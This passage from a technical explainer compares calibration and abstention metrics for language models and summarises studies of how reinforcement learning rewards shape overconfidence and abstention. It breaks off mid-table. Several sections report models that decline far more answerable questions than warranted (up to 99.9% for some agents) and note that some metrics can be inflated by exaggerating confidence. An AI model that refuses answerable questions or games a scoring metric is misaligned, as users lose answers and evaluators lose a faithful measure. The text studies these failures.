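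The rule hides all of Model A's answers, so A's utility is 0. It shows all of Model B's answers, so B's utility is (0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 40)/100 = −0.15. Unlike A, B can tell an easier fifty questions from a harder fifty. Replacing its confidences of 0.99 and 0.80 with 0.9 and 0.3 makes the rule show only the easier fifty answers, which raises B's utility to (0.25 × 45 − 0.75 × 5)/100 = +0.075.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | B, corrected |
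|---|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.295 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.279 | 0.15 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Area under risk–coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Signal-to-noise gain (higher is better) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Coverage at t = 0.75 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
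| Selective risk at t = 0.75 | undefined | 40% | 10% |
| Utility at t = 0.75 (higher is better) | 0 | −0.15 | +0.075 |

A is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC no better than chance, while B is poorly calibrated but has a good AUROC. A has higher utility at a confidence threshold of 0.75, but B does once its confidence scores are corrected.

Terven and colleagues rescaled Qwen3-14B's raw confidence scores using 500 separate questions. The AUROC on the trivia questions stayed at 0.779 because rescaling didn't change the order of the scores, but average coverage fell from 71% to 20% and average utility rose from −0.075 to +0.024.

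### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The ECE for B is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.80| = 0.295. A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Any model can get an ECE near zero by learning its overall accuracy and reporting that as its confidence on every answer, but this doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

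ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might give 0.7 confidence on fifty questions and get 45 right, then give 0.8 on another fifty and get 30 right. With bins a tenth wide, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.2. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all the answers fall in the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With a single bin, ECE checks only whether average confidence matches overall accuracy. Kalai and colleagues call the equivalent match between the average forecast and the average frequency of rain a minimal requirement for a weather forecaster. The statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 definition of calibration is much stricter and requires a match at every forecast value.

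Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If each bin holds a single answer, a perfectly calibrated model that reports 0.7 confidence is off by 0.3 when it is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong, so its average error is 0.42. Wu and colleagues therefore use a smoothed ECE, which replaces the bins with a moving average over nearby confidences.

ECE also depends on which answers go into the calculation. If we compute it only on the answers that B shows, it is 0.295 at t = 0.75. At t = 0.9 the rule hides the fifty answers marked 0.80, and ECE drops to 0.09, though B's stated confidences have not changed. To compare models fairly, we need to compute ECE on all the questions, including those whose answers are hidden.

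Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark covering many academic fields, reports a calibration error alongside accuracy and describes it as indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that this error concerns only the probability attached to an answer. They argue that in many applications it would be better to withhold a wrong answer than to show it with a low probability, particularly to users who ignore such warnings.

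### The Brier score mixes three things

The Brier score, averaged over all answers, needs no bins, but it combines several properties in one number. For models like A and B that use only a few confidence levels, it splits exactly:

Brier = miscalibration + a(1 − a) − separation.

Here a is the overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Separation is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and a. Both averages weight each level by its number of answers.

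Model A's Brier score is 0 + 0.24 − 0 = 0.24, and Model B's is 0.129 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.279. Correcting B's confidence values removes the 0.129 and lowers its score to 0.15. A developer who saw only the two original totals couldn't tell that this correction alone would make B much better than A. For this reason, Terven and colleagues warn against reading a lower Brier score as better calibration.

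A model's accuracy can dominate its Brier score. Wu and colleagues asked several models to attach a confidence to each claim in their solutions to hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Brier score of 0.104, while a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained had 0.251 (lower is better). But 89% of Gemini's claims were right, against 54% of the small model's. With that accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.11 by claiming complete certainty every time, only slightly worse than its actual score. The small model's confidence was better at ranking right claims above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.788 against Gemini's 0.719.

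### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Model B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 1,575 of them the right answer has confidence 0.99 and the wrong one 0.80, and another 750 are ties, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400 = 0.81. Model A's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

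AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If B's confidences had been 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.99 and 0.80, its AUROC would be the same. Wu and colleagues like this measure for comparing weak and strong models because it doesn't depend directly on accuracy, but for the same reason it can't show whether a model is useful. On SimpleQA, one of their small models had a higher AUROC than Grok 4 (0.734 versus 0.664), even though its forced accuracy was only 3.1%, compared with 49.2% for Grok 4.

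A risk–coverage curve includes accuracy. To draw one, rank the answers from most to least confident and plot the selective risk as you move down the list. For B, the risk is about 10% until coverage reaches 50%, then climbs to 40% at full coverage. For A it is flat at 40%, because A gives no reason to keep one answer rather than another. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, 0.19 for B and 0.40 for A. Even a perfect ranking would leave an area of 0.09 here, since a model with 60% accuracy must eventually include its errors. (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which uses this area as a training objective, words coverage as the fraction of abstentions, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

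The risk-coverage curve shows which combinations of risk and coverage a model's ranking allows, but not which one the model reaches at a given threshold. Model B has the same curve before and after correction, but at t = 0.75 the original is at the far right end, with 40% risk, and the corrected version is in the middle, with 10%. The area under the curve also gives coverage between 0 and 5% as much weight as any other range of that width, even though a handful of answers can determine the risk there.

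Which model scores better can depend on how results from different benchmarks are combined. He et al. compared two 30-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks, one trained to follow thresholds in the prompt and one trained with RLCR to state its confidence. The threshold-trained model had the slightly better curve when they pooled all the questions, but the RLCR model did when they gave each benchmark equal weight.

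A better ranking doesn't guarantee positive utility either. On the smaller question set in Terven and colleagues' study, a separately trained scorer raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787 and cut the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.172. Average utility rose from −0.031 to −0.012 but stayed negative, so abstaining on every question would still have scored higher.

### Signal-to-noise gain

Wu and colleagues divide the share of all questions that a model answers correctly by the share it answers wrongly, and call this the signal-to-noise ratio. At t = 0, where the model answers everything, the ratio for both A and B is 60/40 = 1.5. Then they average both shares over every threshold from 0 to 1, take the ratio of the averages, and compare it with the starting ratio:

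gain = log(ratio over all thresholds ÷ ratio at t = 0).

This reduces to something simpler. An answer with confidence q appears at every threshold up to q, so averaging over thresholds counts it with weight q. The starting ratio cancels the effect of accuracy, which leaves

gain = log(average confidence on right answers ÷ average confidence on wrong answers).

After correction, B's average confidence is 0.75 on right answers and 0.375 on wrong ones. The ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm 0.69.

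In this form, the measure has two weaknesses. First, halving every stated confidence leaves the gain unchanged, although the corrected B would then answer nothing at t = 0.75. Second, exaggerating confidence can raise the gain. If B's confidence is 1 on the easier fifty questions, even though it gets one in ten of them wrong, and 0 on the harder fifty, the average confidence on wrong answers falls to 0.125, the ratio becomes 6 and the gain rises to 1.79. Utility averaged over all thresholds falls from 0.225 with calibrated confidences to 0.20 with the exaggerated ones.

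The gain can rank real models differently from the older measures too. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained with Wu and colleagues' log-type reward had a gain of 1.32, and the one trained with their Brier-type reward had a gain of 1.15. But the Brier-type model had the better AUROC, 0.955 against 0.894, and less than half the smoothed calibration error of the log-type model.

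### Testing a policy that never states a confidence

A model that takes a threshold in its prompt and simply answers or declines gives no q to put into any of these formulas, except at the cost of asking for one separately. Its choices are still testable. Wu and colleagues set two conditions for a model to count as behaviorally calibrated:

- Among the questions it answers at threshold t, its accuracy is above t.
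- Among the questions it declines at threshold t, its forced accuracy is below t.

To check the condition on declined questions, the tester runs the same questions again at t = 0, where the model should always answer, and grades its answers. The tester then repeats the procedure at other thresholds.

Accuracy on answered questions isn't enough, because an overcautious policy can easily score well on it. Suppose there are 100 questions, fifty with p = 0.9 and fifty with p = 0.3, and a policy answers only ten of the easier ones at t = 0.5. It gets about nine of the ten right, and 90% is far above the threshold. But if it were forced to answer the forty easier and fifty harder questions it declined, it would get about 51 right, or 57%. This fails the condition on declined questions because it is also above the 50% threshold. The policy's utility is only 0.04, whereas answering all fifty easier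 questions would earn 0.20.

Even the two conditions together can miss overcaution. At t = 0.75, the same policy passes both, because its accuracy is 90% on the questions it answers and would be 57% on those it declines. The second figure is an average over forty easier questions that the policy should have answered and fifty hard ones that it was right to decline, and the hard ones pull it below 75%. The policy's utility is 0.015, a fifth of the 0.075 available. A tester could catch this by forcing the model to answer each declined question many times and examining separately the ones it usually gets right.

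The same model can fail in both ways. Wu and colleagues applied the conditions to several leading models on hard mathematics problems, using a rule that hid answers whose confidence was below the threshold t. The models' accuracy on the answers shown was below t at strict thresholds, and the rule hid too many correct answers at fairly lenient ones.

A model may still decline some questions in a forced run. Wu and colleagues' own model, trained with thresholds in the prompt, did so at t = 0. The tester can't measure such a model's ability on those questions without changing the prompt. Answers also vary from run to run. In the finest-grained test by He and colleagues, on 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, results averaged over 1,024 attempts at each threshold still showed small reversals between neighboring thresholds.

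He and colleagues also use their model's choices to estimate a rough distribution of its confidence. The model declined about 19% of questions at t = 0.1 and about 49% at t = 0.9, so about 30% of questions have an implied confidence between those values. This estimate describes the model's behavior across all the questions. It doesn't require the model to have a fixed confidence for each one, and the model could answer a question at t = 0.7 but say "I don't know" to the same question at t = 0.5.

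### Average overconfidence

He and colleagues turn the condition on answered questions into a number. At each of the ten thresholds 0, 0.1, up to 0.9, they take the amount by which selective accuracy falls short of t, or zero if it doesn't, and average the results:

AOC = average over t of max(0, t − selective accuracy at t).

He and colleagues point out that a model can lower its average overconfidence (AOC) by answering only the questions it is surest of, so they also report a Score, the utility averaged over the same ten thresholds. On the pooled questions, their 4-billion-parameter model had a lower AOC than an RLCR model of the same size (0.013 against 0.090), but also a lower Score (0.214 against 0.235). They interpret this as a trade-off between meeting the target and being useful.

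The RLCR model's 0.090 may come from giving no answers at the 0.9 target and having that scored as an accuracy of zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 93% right when every answer counted, so it could hardly miss a target of 0.9 by answering too much. Its AOC there was still 0.090, exactly the value under this scoring for a model that meets every target up to 0.8 and gives no answers at 0.9. Its AOC was also 0.090 on three other benchmarks. If giving no answers counted as meeting the target, its pooled AOC would be about 0, and the comparison would reverse.

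This choice also affects how our two models compare. Model A answers nothing at thresholds of 0.7 and above, so its AOC is either 0 or 0.24, depending on the convention, while Model B's is 0.03. Under the harsher convention, Model A looks eight times as overconfident as Model B, even though Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B reports 0.80 confidence but is right 30% of the time.

Pooling questions from different benchmarks also hides failures. The 30-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues had an AOC of 0.001 on the pooled questions, which looks like near-perfect compliance. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, its AOC was 0.368. The model gave enough right answers on the easier benchmarks to offset this in the pooled score.

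### Scores with a threshold built in

Some scores look like general measures of honesty but assume one particular threshold. The "truthfulness" score that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use to compare models is

truthfulness = w₁ × correct − w₃ × wrong + w₂ × abstained,

where each outcome is a share of all questions. By the ratio from the theory, this score favors answering when p is above (w₂ + w₃)/(w₁ + w₃). The default weights, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1, match TruthRL's training reward and its threshold of 0.5. Raising w₂ to 0.5 would make it 0.75. The "net score" that Kalai and colleagues discuss, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, has the same built-in 0.5. They consider that an improvement on accuracy's threshold of 0, but not suitable for every use.

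In one of Wei and colleagues' headline results, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents got 56.6% of questions right and 19.4% wrong, for a truthfulness of 37.2. With a three-point penalty for each error, as at t = 0.75, the same answers would score 56.6 − 58.2 = −1.6, slightly below the zero the model would get by abstaining on every question. The model was trained for a threshold of 0.5, so this isn't a fair test of it, but the result matters to someone who needs 75% reliability. A version trained with no advantage for abstaining over being wrong got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and would score higher than the first model at any threshold below about 0.16.

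"Abstention accuracy", which Wu and colleagues report, also uses a threshold of 0.5. It is the share of questions on which the model either shows a right answer or hides a wrong one. A little algebra turns it into

abstention accuracy = (right answers shown − wrong answers shown) + (1 − forced accuracy),

with all three quantities as shares of the questions. The last term is a bonus for being bad at the task, because a model that knows less has more wrong answers to hide. A model with 3% forced accuracy could decline everything and score 97%. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.540 and Grok 4 scored 0.551, which looks like a near tie. Their forced accuracies were 5.8% and 49.2%. Without the bonus, the small model's score is −0.40 and Grok 4's is +0.04.

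### What to report

A reader can judge a policy from its forced accuracy and from its coverage, selective risk and utility at several thresholds. Forced accuracy shows whether training has damaged the model's ability to answer, which high selective accuracy can conceal. Coverage and selective risk show whether the utility comes from answering often or from answering accurately. The baseline is a policy that always abstains, which scores 0. A useful second baseline is a policy that always answers, which scores its forced accuracy minus the threshold t.

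For the two example models, whose forced accuracy is 60%, the utilities look like this, with coverage in brackets:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | B, corrected | Always answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.35 (100%) | +0.35 (100%) | +0.35 (100%) | +0.35 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 (100%) | +0.10 (100%) | +0.20 (50%) | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0 (0%) | −0.15 (100%) | +0.075 (50%) | −0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0 (0%) | −0.025 (50%) | 0 (0%) | −0.35 |

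Testing only at a threshold of 0.25 would show no difference between the models. At 0.5, the corrected B gains utility by declining the harder questions, while A and the original B do no better than a model that can't abstain. Overconfidence lowers the original B's utility by 0.10 at that threshold and makes it negative at 0.75 and 0.95. At 0.95, every model should abstain on all questions, but the original B still answers fifty because its stated confidence on them is 0.99 when it should be 0.9.

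## Experiments with rewards for accuracy alone

Most RLVR rewards accuracy alone, and the effect on calibration depends on how one measures the model's confidence.

Suppose a model answers the bridge question with 1931 in 40% of its attempts, 1932 in 30% and 1933 in 30%, and that these are also the true chances of each answer being correct. If we take those percentages as its confidence, the model is perfectly calibrated. But it is right in only 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 34% of attempts, and would be right in 40% if it always said 1931. The accuracy reward therefore favors raising the probability of 1931 to 100%, which makes confidence measured this way far too high. The reward does not favor raising or lowering the confidence that the model states in words.

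### Calibration before reinforcement learning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. Nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the versions trained further for chat were overconfident.

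Their explanation is that pretraining uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its score, and training should make such an easy improvement. A reward for accuracy alone doesn't correct the model's probabilities in this way.

Reasoning step by step also made pretrained models less well calibrated on mathematics, even without further training. They became underconfident on school problems, because their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of their attempts. An experiment that introduces reasoning and reinforcement learning together therefore can't separate their effects on calibration.

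### Supervised training against GRPO

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answer. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of one task, either answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA or labeling prompts from OpenAI Moderation "Safe" or "Unsafe". They tested each model on other examples from the same source and on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the "decision token", the letter or label that states its choice.

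The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percentage points and averaged over the three model sizes. The last column gives results for a modified version of GRPO, described below.

| Test set | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 / 22.6 | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 | 78.4 / 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.3 / 12.3 | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 | 92.5 / 3.0 |
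| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4 / 19.3 | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 | 88.9 / 7.6 |
| XSTest (new) | 79.8 / 18.9 | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 | 85.4 / 10.3 |

GRPO gained about 3 points more accuracy than supervised training, but its ECE was about twice as high. The models were already extremely overconfident before GRPO, and it lowered their ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, although Yaldiz and colleagues write that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models".

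GRPO lowered ECE by raising accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Before training, the smallest model had 82.2% accuracy and an ECE of 16.2 on OpenAI Moderation, which implies an average confidence of about 98%. After GRPO, its accuracy was 87.8% and its ECE was 12.2, which implies an average confidence of 100%. A rule that hid answers below a confidence threshold would have hidden almost none of them, even with a threshold of 0.99.

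Besides the difference in reward, the supervised models gave their choice immediately, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example responses, significantly damaged calibration, but Yaldiz and colleagues' supervised models were trained only on the correct choice, much like an ordinary classifier.

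### Why the decision token is always certain

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the untrained models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right. They correctly conclude that GRPO had no calibrated responses to reinforce, but a reward for accuracy alone wouldn't have favored such responses anyway.

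To test where the certainty comes from, they then replaced a model's reasoning about one prompt with reasoning from another prompt that had led to a different label (for example, "Unsafe" instead of "Safe"), and asked for the label again. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to a choice, but is little indication of whether the reasoning is right.

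The same would happen with the bridge. If four of ten chains of reasoning ended in 1931, the model might write "1931" with 99% probability at the end of each of those four. The uncertainty would show up only in the disagreement between chains, which Nakkiran and colleagues measured.

Their remedy uses GRPO to train the reasoning and trains the decision token separately. After a correct choice, an extra loss pushes that token's probability toward 1. After a wrong choice, it pushes the probabilities of all the options toward equality. Averaged over every model and test set, accuracy was 86.3%, against 86.0% for plain GRPO, and ECE fell from 13.3 to 8.5. Supervised training had an ECE of 6.3, so the method closed about two-thirds of the gap between plain GRPO and supervised training. Some accuracy was lost on CommonsenseQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 81.8% to 79.2%.

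This loss would leave a model somewhat overconfident even if training minimized it perfectly. With K options and a true probability p of being right, the average target for the chosen option is

p + (1 − p)/K.

For a choice between "Safe" and "Unsafe" with p = 0.7, that is 0.85. At the 88.9% accuracy the models reached on OpenAI Moderation, the excess averages 5.6 points, which is most of the remaining 7.6 points of ECE.

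Isotonic regression did better on that dataset. This correction, fitted after training, maps each confidence level to an observed accuracy, and it brought plain GRPO's ECE below 5 for all three models. But Yaldiz and colleagues don't report how well the corrected confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

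*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that standard GRPO can make a model overconfident even when the reward favors honest predictions, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. The models predicted the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome and were rewarded by the logarithmic score, so the overconfidence came from the algorithm and not from rewarding accuracy alone.

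Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model makes two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The same outcome determines both rewards.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| No (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |

Without the division, the average advantage of predicting 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.55, or about −0.08, so training discourages it. With the division, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training encourages it. The overconfident prediction often gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and when a group has only two predictions, dividing makes the gains and losses the same size. In larger groups this effect is weaker at first, but it grows as the model's predictions become more extreme.

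Bereket and Leskovec tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". After training with standard GRPO, the model predicted 99% for every category above one half and 1% for every category below it, with an ECE of 0.239. Removing the division reduced ECE to 0.002, and two other algorithms that don't divide, PPO and RLOO, were also well calibrated. All four had the same accuracy, 75%, when scored only on which outcome they rated more likely.

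In a repeat of the comparison, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Since the two versions differ only in that step, this is good evidence that the division causes the overconfidence.

It doesn't explain the results of Yaldiz and colleagues. When each question has a fixed answer and the reward is 1 or 0, right responses always have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative one. Dividing changes how much each question counts, but not which responses training reinforces. The problem could return if a model gave the same answer to a question every time and stated its confidence in it, because its responses to that question would be all right or all wrong.

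### Confidence on mathematics problems

Even without the division, some kinds of confidence can become less reliable during training. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a version of GRPO that omitted the division. They measured confidence in a response as the average probability of its tokens, then checked how often a right response had higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. This happened steadily less often as training went on, while accuracy improved.

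Wang and colleagues prove that improving GRPO's objective doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but not that it must make the ranking worse. Their experiment adds stronger evidence. They changed the advantage to give more weight to wrong responses with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, and filtered out some noisy examples. The ranking no longer got worse, and accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's.

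Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured both token probabilities and stated confidence in Qwen3-8B, before and after GRPO. These are averages over five sets of competition and other mathematics problems:

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
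| Stated, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both confidence measures, again alongside higher accuracy, but AUROC fell. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Ma and colleagues call overconfidence a structural consequence of RLVR. They argue that the best policy under an accuracy reward puts all its probability on one correct response. That is too strong, since a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses scores just as well. A model that is always right should also be certain. The model is overconfident if it stays that certain on new questions it gets wrong, a case their proof addresses only briefly.

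None of these experiments trained a well-calibrated reasoning model for accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that such a model would also become overconfident, but they left testing this to future work. So the claim that accuracy rewards destroy good calibration is still mostly a prediction, though the arithmetic in the bridge example makes it plausible for token probabilities. There is solid evidence that these rewards fail to correct overconfidence, and decent evidence that GRPO weakens the ranking of right answers over wrong ones.

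Using a model's stated confidence may not avoid the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in several closed models trained on human preferences, with mixed results for Llama-2-70B-Chat. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities on both ECE and AUROC, before and after training. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than other models, and attributed the advantage to slow, exploratory thinking. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of such thinking, and this required no reinforcement learning.

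### Losing the habit of abstaining

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply received no reward. They used PPO, so GRPO's normalization did not affect the results.

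They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a necessary number missing. After training, abstention fell for all four models on all three test sets, and eleven of the twelve rates were below 10%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 30% to 8% on human-written word problems. A model trained with GRPO shows the same pattern on ordinary factual questions. The version of TruthRL that rewards abstaining no more than a wrong answer declined only 0.2% of them.

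Part of the fall may reflect a change in format, because Shi and colleagues counted only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box as an abstention. A response that explained what was missing and then guessed would count as an answer.

They also ran the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the full point. On the three larger models, abstention on the test sets rose to between 70% and 99%. This comparison keeps the model and algorithm the same, so it shows that the outcome depends on whether abstaining ever earns a reward, not on reinforcement learning itself. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

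Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by as much as 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on mathematics, declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions. This result is harder to interpret because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored at least as well.

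Later attempts at this remedy had mixed results. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones both rose during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested the remedy on search agents, which are models that look things up before answering. Agents trained from scratch became "lazy" and declined as many as 52.2% of questions, while agents that had first learned from examples kept answering unanswerable questions. Giving just 0.05 points for every abstention was worse still, and led agents trained from scratch to decline 99.9% of the time.

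If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining implies a confidence threshold of 5%, so a competent agent should rarely abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a possible explanation. They show that a GRPO step compares the reward for abstaining with the model's current success rate, and they tested this on school mathematics, among other tasks. An agent that initially succeeds less than 5% of the time may therefore learn to abstain before it learns to search, and once it stops trying, it has no successes to learn from.

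## Experiments with a fixed penalty for errors

A fixed penalty for errors implies a confidence threshold for answering, but a model trained with the penalty may not learn to follow that threshold. Several groups have trained models with such penalties, and the results range from models that abstain when they should to models that decline every question.

### A penalty of one point

Wei and colleagues trained their TruthRL models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. TruthRL's reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward, which gives −1 for both abstentions and errors.

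The two rewards differ most in groups with no right answer. The binary reward provides no training signal for these groups, while the three-way reward makes abstentions more likely because they score above the group's average. Wei and colleagues call these groups "pro-abstention", and call a group "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one right answer. During training, abstentions became more common in the pro-abstention groups and rarer in the anti-abstention ones.

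The second label is slightly imprecise. In the bridge example, "I don't know" had a small positive advantage because five answers were wrong and only four were right. Its advantage is negative only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to a single group.

Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. Without retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong across the four sets after binary training. With the three-way reward, it averaged 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. Its coverage was 51.5%, and its selective accuracy was 31.0/51.5, or 60%.

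| Question set | Right, binary reward | Right, three-way reward | Wrong, three-way reward | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 42.8% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 55.0% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 47.4% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 74.7% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 52.1% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 16.4% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 24.2% | 34% |

The three-way reward reduced errors by 42.8 points and right answers by 5.7 points. If the two models know roughly the same things, the cautious one would have got only about 12% of its declined questions right, so most of its abstentions were sensible. The results were good except on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. The model declined three-quarters of them and got two-thirds of the rest wrong, so it would have scored higher by declining everything. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers, which fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, while its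 errors fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

A model trained with TruthRL still answered nearly all questions in subjects it handles well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to say "I don't know" when all its sampled answers to a question were wrong, produced a model that abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

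Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which imply thresholds of 25% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the three models did as follows:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

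They conclude that the neutral reward is best, but their truthfulness score has a 50% threshold built in. At a 75% threshold, where an error loses three points, the model trained for that threshold scores highest. At a 25% threshold, however, the neutral model still narrowly beats the one trained for it.

### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty much more widely. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each λ. (A single model with the penalty in its prompt adjusted far less.)

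Mohamadi and colleagues began with logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five to seven inhabitants and works out who is which. A third of the puzzles are hard, with nested conditions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with an algorithm that leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and solved about 84% of the puzzles. With a penalty of λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. The models with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At λ = 10, over 99% of the answers were right.

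Before reaching that result, the λ = 10 model went through a period, about a quarter of the way through training, when it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By the end this had fallen to about 10%, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The model probably abstained so much early on because its responses often ran past the length limit or were wrong, and both lost many points, so abstaining was the quickest way to improve. It could recover because it still answered occasionally. If 3% of responses are attempts, about one in five groups of eight responses contains at least one attempt, and a correct answer in that group has a large advantage.

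At λ = 20 the model never recovered and ended up declining every puzzle. The λ = 10 model would have done better under the same penalty of 20 points per error, averaging 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for declining them all.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled 16 responses to each of 2,538 test problems.

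| λ | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
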